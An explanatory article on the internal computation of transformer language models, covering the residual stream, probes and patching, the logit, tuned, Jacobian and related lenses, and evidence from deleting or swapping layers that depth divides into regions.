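# How large language models process text layer by layer

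## Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It takes in the text as a series of short pieces, passes them through a stack of layers that all have the same basic structure, and outputs a probability for every piece that could come next. Almost all such models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Training adjusts the weights of all the layers together to improve the predictions. Nobody assigns each layer a job, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one does. Experiments support only part of the common summary that early layers determine what the words mean and late layers prepare the output. Researchers still disagree on whether the layers divide into stages at all.

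### From text to vectors and back

Suppose a model has to continue the text "The bank of the river was". A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words like these usually get one token each, while a rarer word such as "stragglers" may be split into "st", "rag" and "glers". GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, as the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist explains in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers and represents each token as a vector of 1,600 numbers.

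Each token's starting vector comes from the embedding, a table with one learned row per token. "Bank" gets the same row whether the text concerns money or rivers. GPT-2 then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text; some other models build this information into attention instead. The model then keeps one vector at each token position, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to.

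Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head computes three smaller vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. It scores how well the query at the current position matches the keys at other positions, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. At "was", for example, one head might put most of its weight on "bank" and so copy over information about the verb's subject.

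The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each position's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get the activations of a larger number of units called neurons, typically four times as many as the vector has numbers. It then applies a non-linear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a rough division of labour in which attention mostly moves and combines information across positions, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts.

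Both parts add their output to the stream:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream at one position as it enters layer $l$. The MLP works on the stream after attention has added to it. In most current models, attention and the MLP each receive a normalized copy of the stream, rescaled to a standard size. The formula omits this step.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a fixed matrix $W_U$, to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the vocabulary held only "muddy", "steep" and "closed", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax would give them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The software around the model picks a token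 from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

### What the additive form implies

Applying the update layer after layer makes the stream a running total:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \left(\text{attention output}_l + \text{MLP output}_l\right)$$

Whatever layer 3 writes therefore stays in the sum to the end unless a later layer writes its negative. Some neurons may do this, since their output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. Each later layer receives only the total. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the example of layer 30, which cannot re-read layer 3's output separately from what the layers in between have added.

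The sum also makes it easy for layers to share coordinates. A direction that stands for "plural noun" at layer 10 can still stand for it at layer 40, though nothing in the architecture requires this. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist imagines a model in which every layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way. All the information would survive, but the unembedding would turn the intermediate vectors into nonsense. The post gives two reasons why training tends not to produce such models. A residual layer can very easily learn to leave its input unchanged, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. However, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that representations drift from layer to layer, and that applying the unembedding to the middle layers of BLOOM and GPT-Neo failed to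 give plausible predictions. We therefore have to measure how far a given layer works in token space, the coordinates in which the unembedding converts a vector into scores over the vocabulary.

Many descriptions of the transformer go further and call the residual stream linear. John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, disputes that the word is useful in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. Suppose a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream after layer 10. The stream after layer 40 does not shift by $v$, or by any simple function of it, because layers 11 to 40 all receive a changed input. Their MLPs and normalizations are non-linear, so their own contributions change in ways that are hard to foresee. Hewitt also points out that one can write any layered network as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest layer and 0 on the others. Interventions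 that add vectors to the stream do often work, but on his argument the evidence for them has to come from experiments, because the architecture does not guarantee that they will work.

Some recent models have given up the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes several parallel streams, stacked in a matrix $X_l$, with the update

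$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$$

$A_l$ blends the streams into a single input for the layer $F_l$, $C_l$ spreads the layer's output back over the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another. The entries of $B_l$ are non-negative and each of its rows and columns sums to 1, which prevents the mixing from amplifying the signal as it passes through many layers. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, built the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on another replacement, Attention Residuals. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes the full form, in which each layer receives a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier layer outputs, so layer 30 can draw mainly on layer 3. The full form keeps every earlier output in memory. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a version that uses less memory by storing summaries of whole blocks of layers. These designs matter for research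 on depth because, according to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream and do not transfer directly to models with several.

### Depth, position and the causal mask

We can picture the computation as a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Position is a token's place in the text, and depth is a layer's place in the stack. Researchers often give depth as a percentage so that they can compare models of different sizes. For example, layer 12 of 48 is at 25% depth. Information moves up a column through the residual stream, and only attention moves it between columns.

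GPT-2 and most current chat models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. A causal mask enforces this by setting the attention weight on all later positions to zero. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the next token instead of learning to predict it.

For an ambiguous word, the order of the context matters. In "The bank of the river was", the column for "bank" has access only to "The" and "bank". No number of layers can bring "river" into it, and the vector there would be the same if the text were "The bank of England". The model can combine "bank" and "river" only at "river" or later positions, where attention can read from both columns. In "The river bank was", "river" comes first, so the layers can settle the meaning at "bank" itself. If an experiment examines only the ambiguous word's own position,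 its results will therefore depend on the word order of its test sentences.

The grid also limits when information can move between positions. A head in layer 20 at "was" reads the residual stream at "bank" as it enters layer 20, so it can't use anything that layers 21 to 48 compute there. Those results can still influence later positions in deeper layers, or help determine an output token, which then enters the first layer on the next run.

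Researchers sometimes work around the mask by changing the input. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) wanted to relate each token's vector to all the others in a paragraph. They gave decoder-only models the paragraph twice and measured only the second copy, whose tokens could draw on the whole text by attending to the first copy.

### Measures and tests

Much of the evidence about depth comes from comparing probability distributions. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. The three-word example above, with 67%, 24% and 9%, has an entropy of 1.20 bits. Three equally likely words would have 1.58 bits, and a certain prediction would have zero.

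KL divergence measures how far one distribution $Q$ departs from another, $P$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

If the final layer gives the example distribution and an early layer gives the three words equal probability, the KL divergence of the early guess from the final one is 0.38 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.45 bits. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a true distance, and a plot of it against depth does not measure the length of a path from input to output.

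Researchers usually compare the vectors themselves by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two of them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.71. The measure ignores length, and Liu and colleagues criticise it for this. They found that the direction of certain token vectors, which they call magnets, predicts the lengths of the other vectors in the same text.

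A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a layer's activations. To test whether layer 10 distinguishes the two kinds of bank, they would collect the vectors at "bank" from many labelled sentences, train the probe on some of them and check its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, since the residual stream can carry content that no later layer reads. The probe may also have learned to compute the property from simpler information in the vector. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it may take a form that the probe cannot read. Barez and colleagues therefore treat probing as a source of hypotheses. They recommend simple probes and control tasks, which measure how well a probe can perform through its own learning alone.

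To test whether a model uses the information in an activation, researchers have to change the activation. In activation patching, they replace an activation in one run with the same component's activation from another. For example, they might take the vector at "bank" from "The river bank was" and insert it at the same layer in a run on "The savings bank was". If "muddy" becomes more likely as the next word and "closed" less likely, the vector carries information that the rest of the model uses. In ablation, researchers remove a component or direction, usually by setting it to zero, and see what the model does worse. Liu and colleagues zeroed the vectors of one kind of magnet, mostly function words such as "the", in the early layers of a model they had trained to label parts of speech. Its accuracy fell from 91% to below 10%. They also zeroed the vectors of an equal number of random tokens,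 a control that is needed because zeroing any vector does some damage.

Interventions can mislead too. Researchers choose which layer, component and position to patch, and the result holds only for that choice. Transformers can also hold the same information in several components, so removing one copy may barely change the output even though the model relies on that information.

### Accounts of depth up to 2022

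*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) popularised the idea that layers work in a recognisable order. BERT, a Google model from 2018, has no causal mask, so every position receives information from the whole sentence. Older language-processing software analysed text in fixed steps, from parts of speech up to coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Tenney and colleagues froze BERT's weights and trained probes for eight such tasks, then measured which layers the probes drew on most and how much the score rose with each added layer. In the 24-layer version, both measures gave the same order: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread across nearly all of them. The order held on average,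 but individual sentences often departed from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place, and switched to an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying it as the thing that got "smoked". Many cases needed almost no depth, with 89% of part-of-speech labels correct from the embeddings alone. Tenney and colleagues cautioned that finding a pattern with a probe does not reveal how the model uses it, and later researchers contested the pipeline idea largely because it rested on probes.

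Work on GPT-style models first focused on how they form their output. In 2020, nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* introduced the logit lens, which applies the model's own unembedding to intermediate layers. It showed that GPT-2's provisional guesses often came close to its final prediction well before the last layer. Two years later, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic drew attention to how models process their input. They inspected individual neurons in models of up to 64 layers, which they had trained with a modified MLP to make the neurons easier to interpret. Many neurons in early layers responded to words that the tokenizer had split, such as one that fired on "ing" when it completed "Trending". They called this joining of fragments "de-tokenization". They also proposed a rough layout in which early layers assemble tokens into words and phrases, middle layers handle more abstract ideas,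 and late layers convert words back into tokens, but they described it as very preliminary.

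## Reading a prediction out of an intermediate layer

In the middle of a model, the residual stream is a vector of thousands of unlabeled numbers. A lens converts this vector into scores over the vocabulary, so that a researcher can look at a few words instead. The main lenses all end with the model's own last steps, normalization and the unembedding, but differ in what they do to the vector first. The logit lens doesn't change it, the tuned lens applies a map trained to predict the model's output, and the Jacobian lens (J-lens) applies an estimate of how the vector affects the outputs that follow. Much of the evidence about what happens at each depth is based on the layer where a word first appears in a lens's output, and that layer depends heavily on which lens is used.

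### The logit lens

To use the logit lens, a researcher runs the model on a text, saves the residual stream at some layer and applies the final steps to it straight away:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_l))$$

At the last layer this gives the model's real output. At earlier layers it gives the output the model would produce if the remaining layers left the vector unchanged. *U-Space* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, describes this as approximating those layers by the identity. Researchers usually display the results as a grid with one cell for each layer and token position. Each cell holds the top token, along with its probability, its rank or the entropy of the distribution.

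The logit lens works only if a concept points in roughly the same direction at the intermediate layer as at the output, which the architecture does not guarantee. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden backdoors in fine-tuned models, reports that the method also favours certain tokens whatever the text, and that it fails on OPT and BLOOM.

Even a clear readout can be misleading. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. The model may also rely on information that never reaches the top of the ranking.

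### The tuned lens

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* introduced a correction for the drift between layers. It gives each layer its own matrix $A_l$ and constant vector $b_l$, called the bias:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l))$$

The researchers freeze the model, run it on ordinary text and adjust $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the trained lens was more predictive and less biased than the logit lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters.

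*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from such readouts that factual information often emerges much earlier than the logit lens suggests. However, the trained map may supply part of the answer itself, so better predictions alone do not establish that the information emerged earlier. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared the lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to identify Mars to arrive at the colour red. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% depth onwards. In the J-lens readout, "color" came first, then "Mars", then "red". "Mars" sometimes appeared in the tuned lens's list too, but below guesses about the output.

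This follows from the training objective. If a vector that encodes Mars usually leads to the output "red", a map scores better by translating the vector as "red" than as "Mars". Neel Nanda's *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026) similarly explains that regression finds what the final layer will probably contain in a given context, including associated concepts that later layers have yet to compute.

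In the early layers, the tuned lens has a different fault. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens's matrix did almost nothing. When they removed the bias $b_l$, the readout became almost identical to the logit lens's. Since $b_l$ is the same for every text, the tuned lens's better predictions in these layers did not come from extracting more information from the vector.

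### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens measures how changes at an intermediate layer affect the final layer, instead of fitting a prediction. A very slight increase in one number in the residual stream at layer 20 passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vectors at that position and at later ones. A matrix called the Jacobian contains these effects. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in the $i$-th number of the final vector per unit of change in the $j$-th number at layer 20. Researchers compute it by backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients for training.

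In a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes the general effect of a concept with the use that the model happens to make of it there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over positions and over about 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the vector that changes, and $t'$ is that position or any later one. This produces one square matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers above:

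$$\text{J-lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l))$$

If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. A token ranks highly in the J-lens if, on average across contexts, the vector makes the model more likely to output that token now or later. The estimate extrapolates, because a Jacobian describes the effect of a tiny change, while the lens multiplies the Jacobian by the whole vector.

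A toy example shows how far the two lenses can diverge. Take a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, ignore normalization, and let the vector at some layer be $h = (2, 0.5)$. Suppose the later layers on average turn vectors by 90 degrees, so that

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = (-0.5,\; 2)$$

Each token's score is the product of its row in the unembedding with $h$ for the logit lens, or with $Jh$ for the J-lens:

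| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Logit lens: score (probability) | J-lens: score (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | (1, 0) | 2 (81%) | −0.5 (6%) |
| "spider" | (0, 1) | 0.5 (18%) | 2 (77%) |
| "eight" | (−1, 0) | −2 (1%) | 0.5 (17%) |

The logit lens gives "the" and the J-lens gives "spider" when each is applied to the same vector. The logit lens assumes that the layer already uses the output's coordinates, whereas the J-lens corrects for the rotation that later layers will apply.

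The J-lens also benefits from including later positions. Nanda notes that versions restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens. He explains that in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model already retrieves basketball at "Jordan", where "basketball" is an unlikely next token but a plausible later one.

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a concept, known to the researchers, that appears in neither the prompt nor the next token. These included misspelled words, arithmetic with several operations and the first lines of rhyming couplets. The J-lens recovered the concepts best in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and for passages that hint at an unnamed concept, and larger for the rest. The tuned lens came last. On the two-step questions,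 ablating the J-lens direction for the hidden concept also changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as ablating the direction from either of the other lenses. A J-lens averaged over as few as 10 prompts still beat the other lenses, so the method takes little compute. Nanda and two collaborators reproduced several of the findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts.

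However, the J-lens did worse than even the logit lens at predicting the next token through most of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Gurnee and colleagues accept this, since they did not design it to anticipate the output. Their result affects how much weight to give *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a test by a self-described beginner. On 60 prompts, the J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It also did worse on the five tokens after that, which is harder to dismiss because the J-lens is meant to cover later outputs. But the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and neither the next-token test nor the later-token test looked for hidden intermediate concepts. The J-lens may also offer little on models this small.

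The same post shows how easily a scoring rule can overrate a lens. With all but the largest 1% of the entries in $J_l$ set to zero, the J-lens appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers because it ranked commas, spaces and other common tokens highly. Only nine different tokens ranked first across all 60 prompts.

### J-space and the coordinate swap

Each row of the matrix $W_U J_l$, called a J-lens vector, is a direction in the residual stream at layer $l$ that corresponds to one token. In the toy example, the J-lens vectors are (0, −1) for "the", (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "eight". The dot product of each vector with $h$ is that token's J-lens score.

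A real vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has numbers. One can therefore write any activation as a combination of J-lens vectors, and usually in many different ways, so the fact that such a combination exists tells us nothing. Gurnee and colleagues add two restrictions: the combination may use only a few vectors, and none of them may have a negative weight. The J-space at a layer is the set of all points that satisfy both. For a limit of $k$ vectors, it consists of every

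$$x = \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0,\; |S| = k$$

where $v_i$ is the J-lens vector of token $i$ and $S$ is any choice of $k$ tokens. The researchers usually set $k$ at 25 or lower, having found that only about that many J-lens vectors are meaningfully active at once. Each choice of tokens defines a cone, and the J-space is the union of all these cones. Unlike an ordinary subspace, it does not contain every sum of its own members.

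The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point to it in the J-space. With $k = 1$, the toy J-space consists of three rays, one along each J-lens vector. The nearest point to (2, 0.5) is (2, 0) on the "spider" ray, which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.5). The J-space component therefore accounts for 94% of the vector's squared length. In Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, it never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the activations.

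J-lens vectors also provide a way to edit an activation. A researcher can strengthen a concept by adding a multiple of its vector, or ablate it by removing the activation's component in that direction. The coordinate swap exchanges two concepts. For a source token $s$ and a target token $t$, it places their J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, finds how much of each the activation contains, exchanges the two amounts and writes the result back:

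$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

$V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which finds the two amounts without counting any overlap between the vectors twice. $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. If we add a third number to the toy activation to make it (2, 0.5, 3), "spider" has the coordinate 2 and "eight" has 0.5. After the swap, the activation is (0.5, 2, 3), and the J-lens ranks "eight" first. The third number stays the same because its direction is at right angles to both vectors.

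In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped in "Rugby" at all positions, the model answered "Rugby". The swap may only have pushed that word into the output, because a J-lens vector by construction tends to promote its own token. Swaps avoid this problem when the exchanged concept never appears in the answer, and researchers have used such swaps to study two-step questions. Failed swaps are also hard to interpret, because most occurred where the source concept's J-lens vector was only weakly active, which left little to exchange.

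### A short-horizon, sparse forecast

In August 2026, Yan, Ding and colleagues, in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, examined what the average Jacobian estimates. As their target they took the average of the final-layer vectors at a position and all later ones:

$$y_t = \mathbb{E}_{t' \ge t}\left[h_{\text{final},t'}\right]$$

The best linear prediction of $y$ from $h$, in the sense of least squares, has the slope matrix

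$$W^{*} = \text{Cov}(y, h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

They then used a 1981 result by the statistician Charles Stein to show that the average Jacobian equals $W^{*}$ exactly if the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. In that case, the J-lens is the best linear prediction of what the final layer will contain from this position on.

For example, suppose $h$ is a single number and $f(h) = h^3$, which has slope $3h^2$. If $h$ follows the standard Gaussian distribution, the average slope and the least-squares slope are both 3. If $h$ is instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average slope is 1 and the least-squares slope is 0.6.

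Jacobians and regression would give the same matrix on Gaussian activations, which complicates Nanda's contrast between them. In practice the two lenses still differ, because real activations are not Gaussian and because the tuned lens fits only the output at the current position, while the J-lens also covers later positions. Yan and colleagues measured two sources of error for Qwen3-8B, the non-linearity of the later layers and the activations' departure from a Gaussian distribution. Both were smaller in layers closer to the output, which would help to explain why J-lens readouts are poor in early layers.

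They next measured how much each pair of positions contributes to the average, using the pair's energy, the squared size of the Jacobian from position $t$ to position $t'$. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the energy. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to one just after it, so the vector mainly affected upcoming tokens. The remaining strong pairs clustered at a few special positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. The J-lens readout is thus mostly a short-range forecast, with additional contributions from these special positions.

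If the other pairs mainly add noise, leaving them out should help. Yan and colleagues rebuilt the lens from only the strongest pairs and counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept reached the top 10. The average count rose from 18.7 for the ordinary J-lens to 22.1 with the top 20% of pairs and 22.0 with the top 10%, but fell to 16.5 with the top 1%. Two-step factual questions did not benefit. The researchers also tried to separate the two patterns. Using only each position's effects on itself gave 17.1, and excluding those effects gave 15.0, so both versions kept most of the ordinary J-lens's recall but neither matched it. The researchers describe the work as still in progress, and they tested only one model.

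### Repairs for the early layers

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, J-lens readouts are noisy and mostly impossible to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether those layers hold nothing that a word could express or whether the lens fails to read what they hold. The lens could plausibly fail there because the Jacobian of an early layer passes through every later layer, so errors can build up.

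The R-lens, from Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, changes how backpropagation handles three operations and leaves the rest of the J-lens recipe alone. All three changes address the extrapolation from a tiny change to a whole vector:

- Normalization divides a vector by its own size, so doubling the vector has no effect on the result. If we multiply the ordinary Jacobian of this step by the vector itself, we get zero, as though the vector contributed nothing. The R-lens treats the divisor as a constant.
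- Many MLPs use a non-linear function that multiplies a number $z$ by a factor between 0 and 1, which itself depends on $z$. The R-lens holds this factor constant too.
- The MLPs in many current models also multiply two branches together. If both branches equal 3, the product is 9, but adding up each branch's value times its gradient gives 18. The R-lens assigns half of the effect to each branch, which restores the total of 9.

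These rules change the gradients but not the model's activations or outputs, as the description of the released files, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, notes. A researcher can therefore compare the two lenses on the same run.

In Blank and colleagues' examples, the R-lens revealed some concepts at much earlier layers than the J-lens did. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens gave "Japan" at the token "sushi" by layer 2, while the J-lens did so only at layer 14. At "Jordan" in the basketball sentence, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the J-lens. For the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, but the J-lens never showed it at that position.

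When "Japan" appears in an early layer's readout, it might be only a word association that the model doesn't use. To test this, they removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept on 30 two-step questions. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens directions reduced accuracy much more than removing those of the J-lens or the logit lens. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many MLPs, when directions were removed from only the first half of the layers. The R-lens also gave no better readouts than the J-lens on the smallest dense model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model. Its advantage grew with model size and was greatest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In larger models, then, at least some of the noise in early readouts comes from the J-lens rather than from a lack of content in those layers.

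The J++ lens addresses a different weakness of the J-lens, which weights every source position equally. Ayonrinde and Lindsey reported in *Circuits Updates* in October 2026 that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. They sorted the activations at each layer into clusters, estimated a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combined the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also adopts the R-lens's backpropagation rules and filters out tokens that appear for no good reason. It still uses one matrix per layer, so that matrix can replace $J_l$ directly. In their tests, the J++ lens recovered intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, though they present the result as preliminary.

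### Concepts longer than one token

Every lens so far can only rank single tokens. A model may represent a black hole, but the readout can show only "black", which would also fit black coffee. Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" does not solve this, because "hole black" would have the same sum. The output is also a flat list, so, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them.

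Their template lens gives each of about 12,700 common words a vector of its own, however many tokens the word has. For each word $w$, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. They then averaged the model's activations at the end of the passages to get $\mu_w$, and computed

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. The vector $t_w$ points in the direction that best separates contexts leading to $w$ from the others. In a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the stated nationality from Russian to German. Swaps using the first token of each name did not work. Like the tuned lens, however, the template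 lens learns from what comes next, and it too sometimes skips to the answer. It can also find only words on its list. A related method, the oracle lens, trains a second model to propose free phrases, at a much higher cost.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) avoids both the fixed list and the extra training. Its method, Concept Lens, takes first-token clues such as "black" from an ordinary lens and has the model complete them into candidate phrases, with the original prompt as context. It then places each candidate in a fixed text, collects the activations that follow and uses them to build a vector for the whole phrase. The final score depends on how well this vector matches the original activation.

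Gong and colleagues tested Concept Lens on 2,400 two-step questions and five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. It placed the hidden concept in the top 10 for 36.6% of questions when it started from the J-lens and 54.5% when it started from the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. The candidates might come from the prompt alone, since the models completed the concept correctly in 89.9% of cases when given the prompt and the correct first token, without access to the activation. The separate scoring step is meant to guard against this, and the researchers also found that swapping the phrase vectors changed the models' answers in the expected direction. Most misses happened because the right phrase was never among the candidates. When the researchers added it by hand, it reached the top 10 for 80% to 99% of the questions.

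### Methods that write descriptions

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a model to generate a text description of one of its own activations. A researcher might save the vector at "hole" in a text about black holes and then run a second prompt such as "Paris: a city in France. Mozart: an Austrian composer. x:". At a chosen layer of the second run, the researcher replaces the vector at "x" with the saved one. The model then continues the pattern, perhaps with "a region of space that light cannot escape".

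Patchscopes needs little preparation and can produce whole phrases, but a fluent description may be wrong. Gong and colleagues cite evidence that familiar word associations can override the information in the inserted activation. The layers above the insertion point also process the activation further, so the model may have retrieved a fact in the description only during the second run. Patchscopes is therefore a poor guide to which layer retrieved that fact in the original run.

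Natural language autoencoders go further by using models trained specifically for this task. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one language model, the verbalizer, to convert an activation into text, and another, the reconstructor, to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers judge a description by how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*). They used the method to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped them find the training data responsible.

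A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that every statement in the text is true. Gurnee and colleagues warn that because the two models train together, the verbalizer may learn to invent details that the reconstructor then learns to use. Because of this risk, the verbalizer's sentences need independent checks, even though they are easier to read than a list of tokens.

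### When a concept first appears

The differences between lenses matter most for claims about timing. Gurnee and colleagues compared the top tokens of the logit, tuned and J-lenses at each depth of Sonnet 4.5. Up to about 33% depth, no two lenses agreed on any tokens. Between roughly 38% and 58%, the J-lens began to show intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly missed. From about 62%, the J-lens and logit lens converged, while the tuned lens continued to show the eventual output. All three agreed only in the last few layers. The researchers relate these bands to a division of the model into regions, but the R-lens results suggest that a better lens could shift some of the apparent boundaries.

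Even for ordinary next-token predictions, it is uncertain at which layer the prediction first appears. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the logit and tuned lenses to 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model and recorded how often each ranked the correct next token first. Counting the first layer as 0, accuracy passed 10% at layer 2 under the tuned lens and at layer 6 under the logit lens. Both reached 39% at the last layer. Under the tuned lens, the correct token ranked first at one or more layers in 47% of cases, so in about 8% of all cases (47% minus 39%) it ranked first at some layer but not at the last.

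Probes provide a separate way to check how late a lens detects a concept. Blank and colleagues trained probes to distinguish ten concepts of the same kind, such as ten famous athletes, and recorded the earliest layer at which accuracy reached 99%. The R-lens generally detected the concepts later than that layer, but considerably closer to it than the J-lens did. For landmarks, the R-lens detected them before that layer. Some delay is expected because a probe chooses among only ten options, while a lens has to rank the right token above a whole vocabulary. The model may therefore have computed a concept by layer 10 even if the word for it is missing from that layer's readout.

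## Evidence that depth is divided into regions

All the layers of a transformer have the same structure, so any differences in what they do must come from training. Researchers have looked for these differences by damaging one layer at a time to see where damage matters, and by comparing layers' representations to find the depths where they change quickly. The two most detailed proposals are a four-stage account from 2024, based on small open models, and Anthropic's July 2026 account of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has three regions. Both separate the early and late layers from the middle ones, but they place the borders at different depths.

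### Deleting and swapping layers

Each layer in a transformer adds its output to a running sum, so deleting a layer removes only one term. In a network without residual connections, a layer's output is the next layer's entire input, and deleting one layer usually ruins everything after it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* describes deleting each layer in turn and measuring perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other raised perplexity almost imperceptibly. Veit and colleagues found much the same in 2016 in residual networks for images, where the first layer was also unusually important.

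Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, examined the effect more closely by deleting layers and swapping neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and four Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, with 24 to 32. To delete a layer, they set the output of its attention and MLP parts to zero, so that the residual stream passed through unchanged. To swap two layers, they reversed their order, for example by running layer 11 before layer 10. Without retraining the models, they compared each altered model with the intact one on a million tokens of text, by KL divergence, by the change in entropy and by how often both ranked the same token first.

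The altered models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions, and models with more layers held up better. The first layer was the main exception. When the researchers deleted or moved it, the model spread its probability thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in the Pythia models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. Deleting or moving a layer between the two ends changed little. Scores on three benchmarks followed the same pattern.

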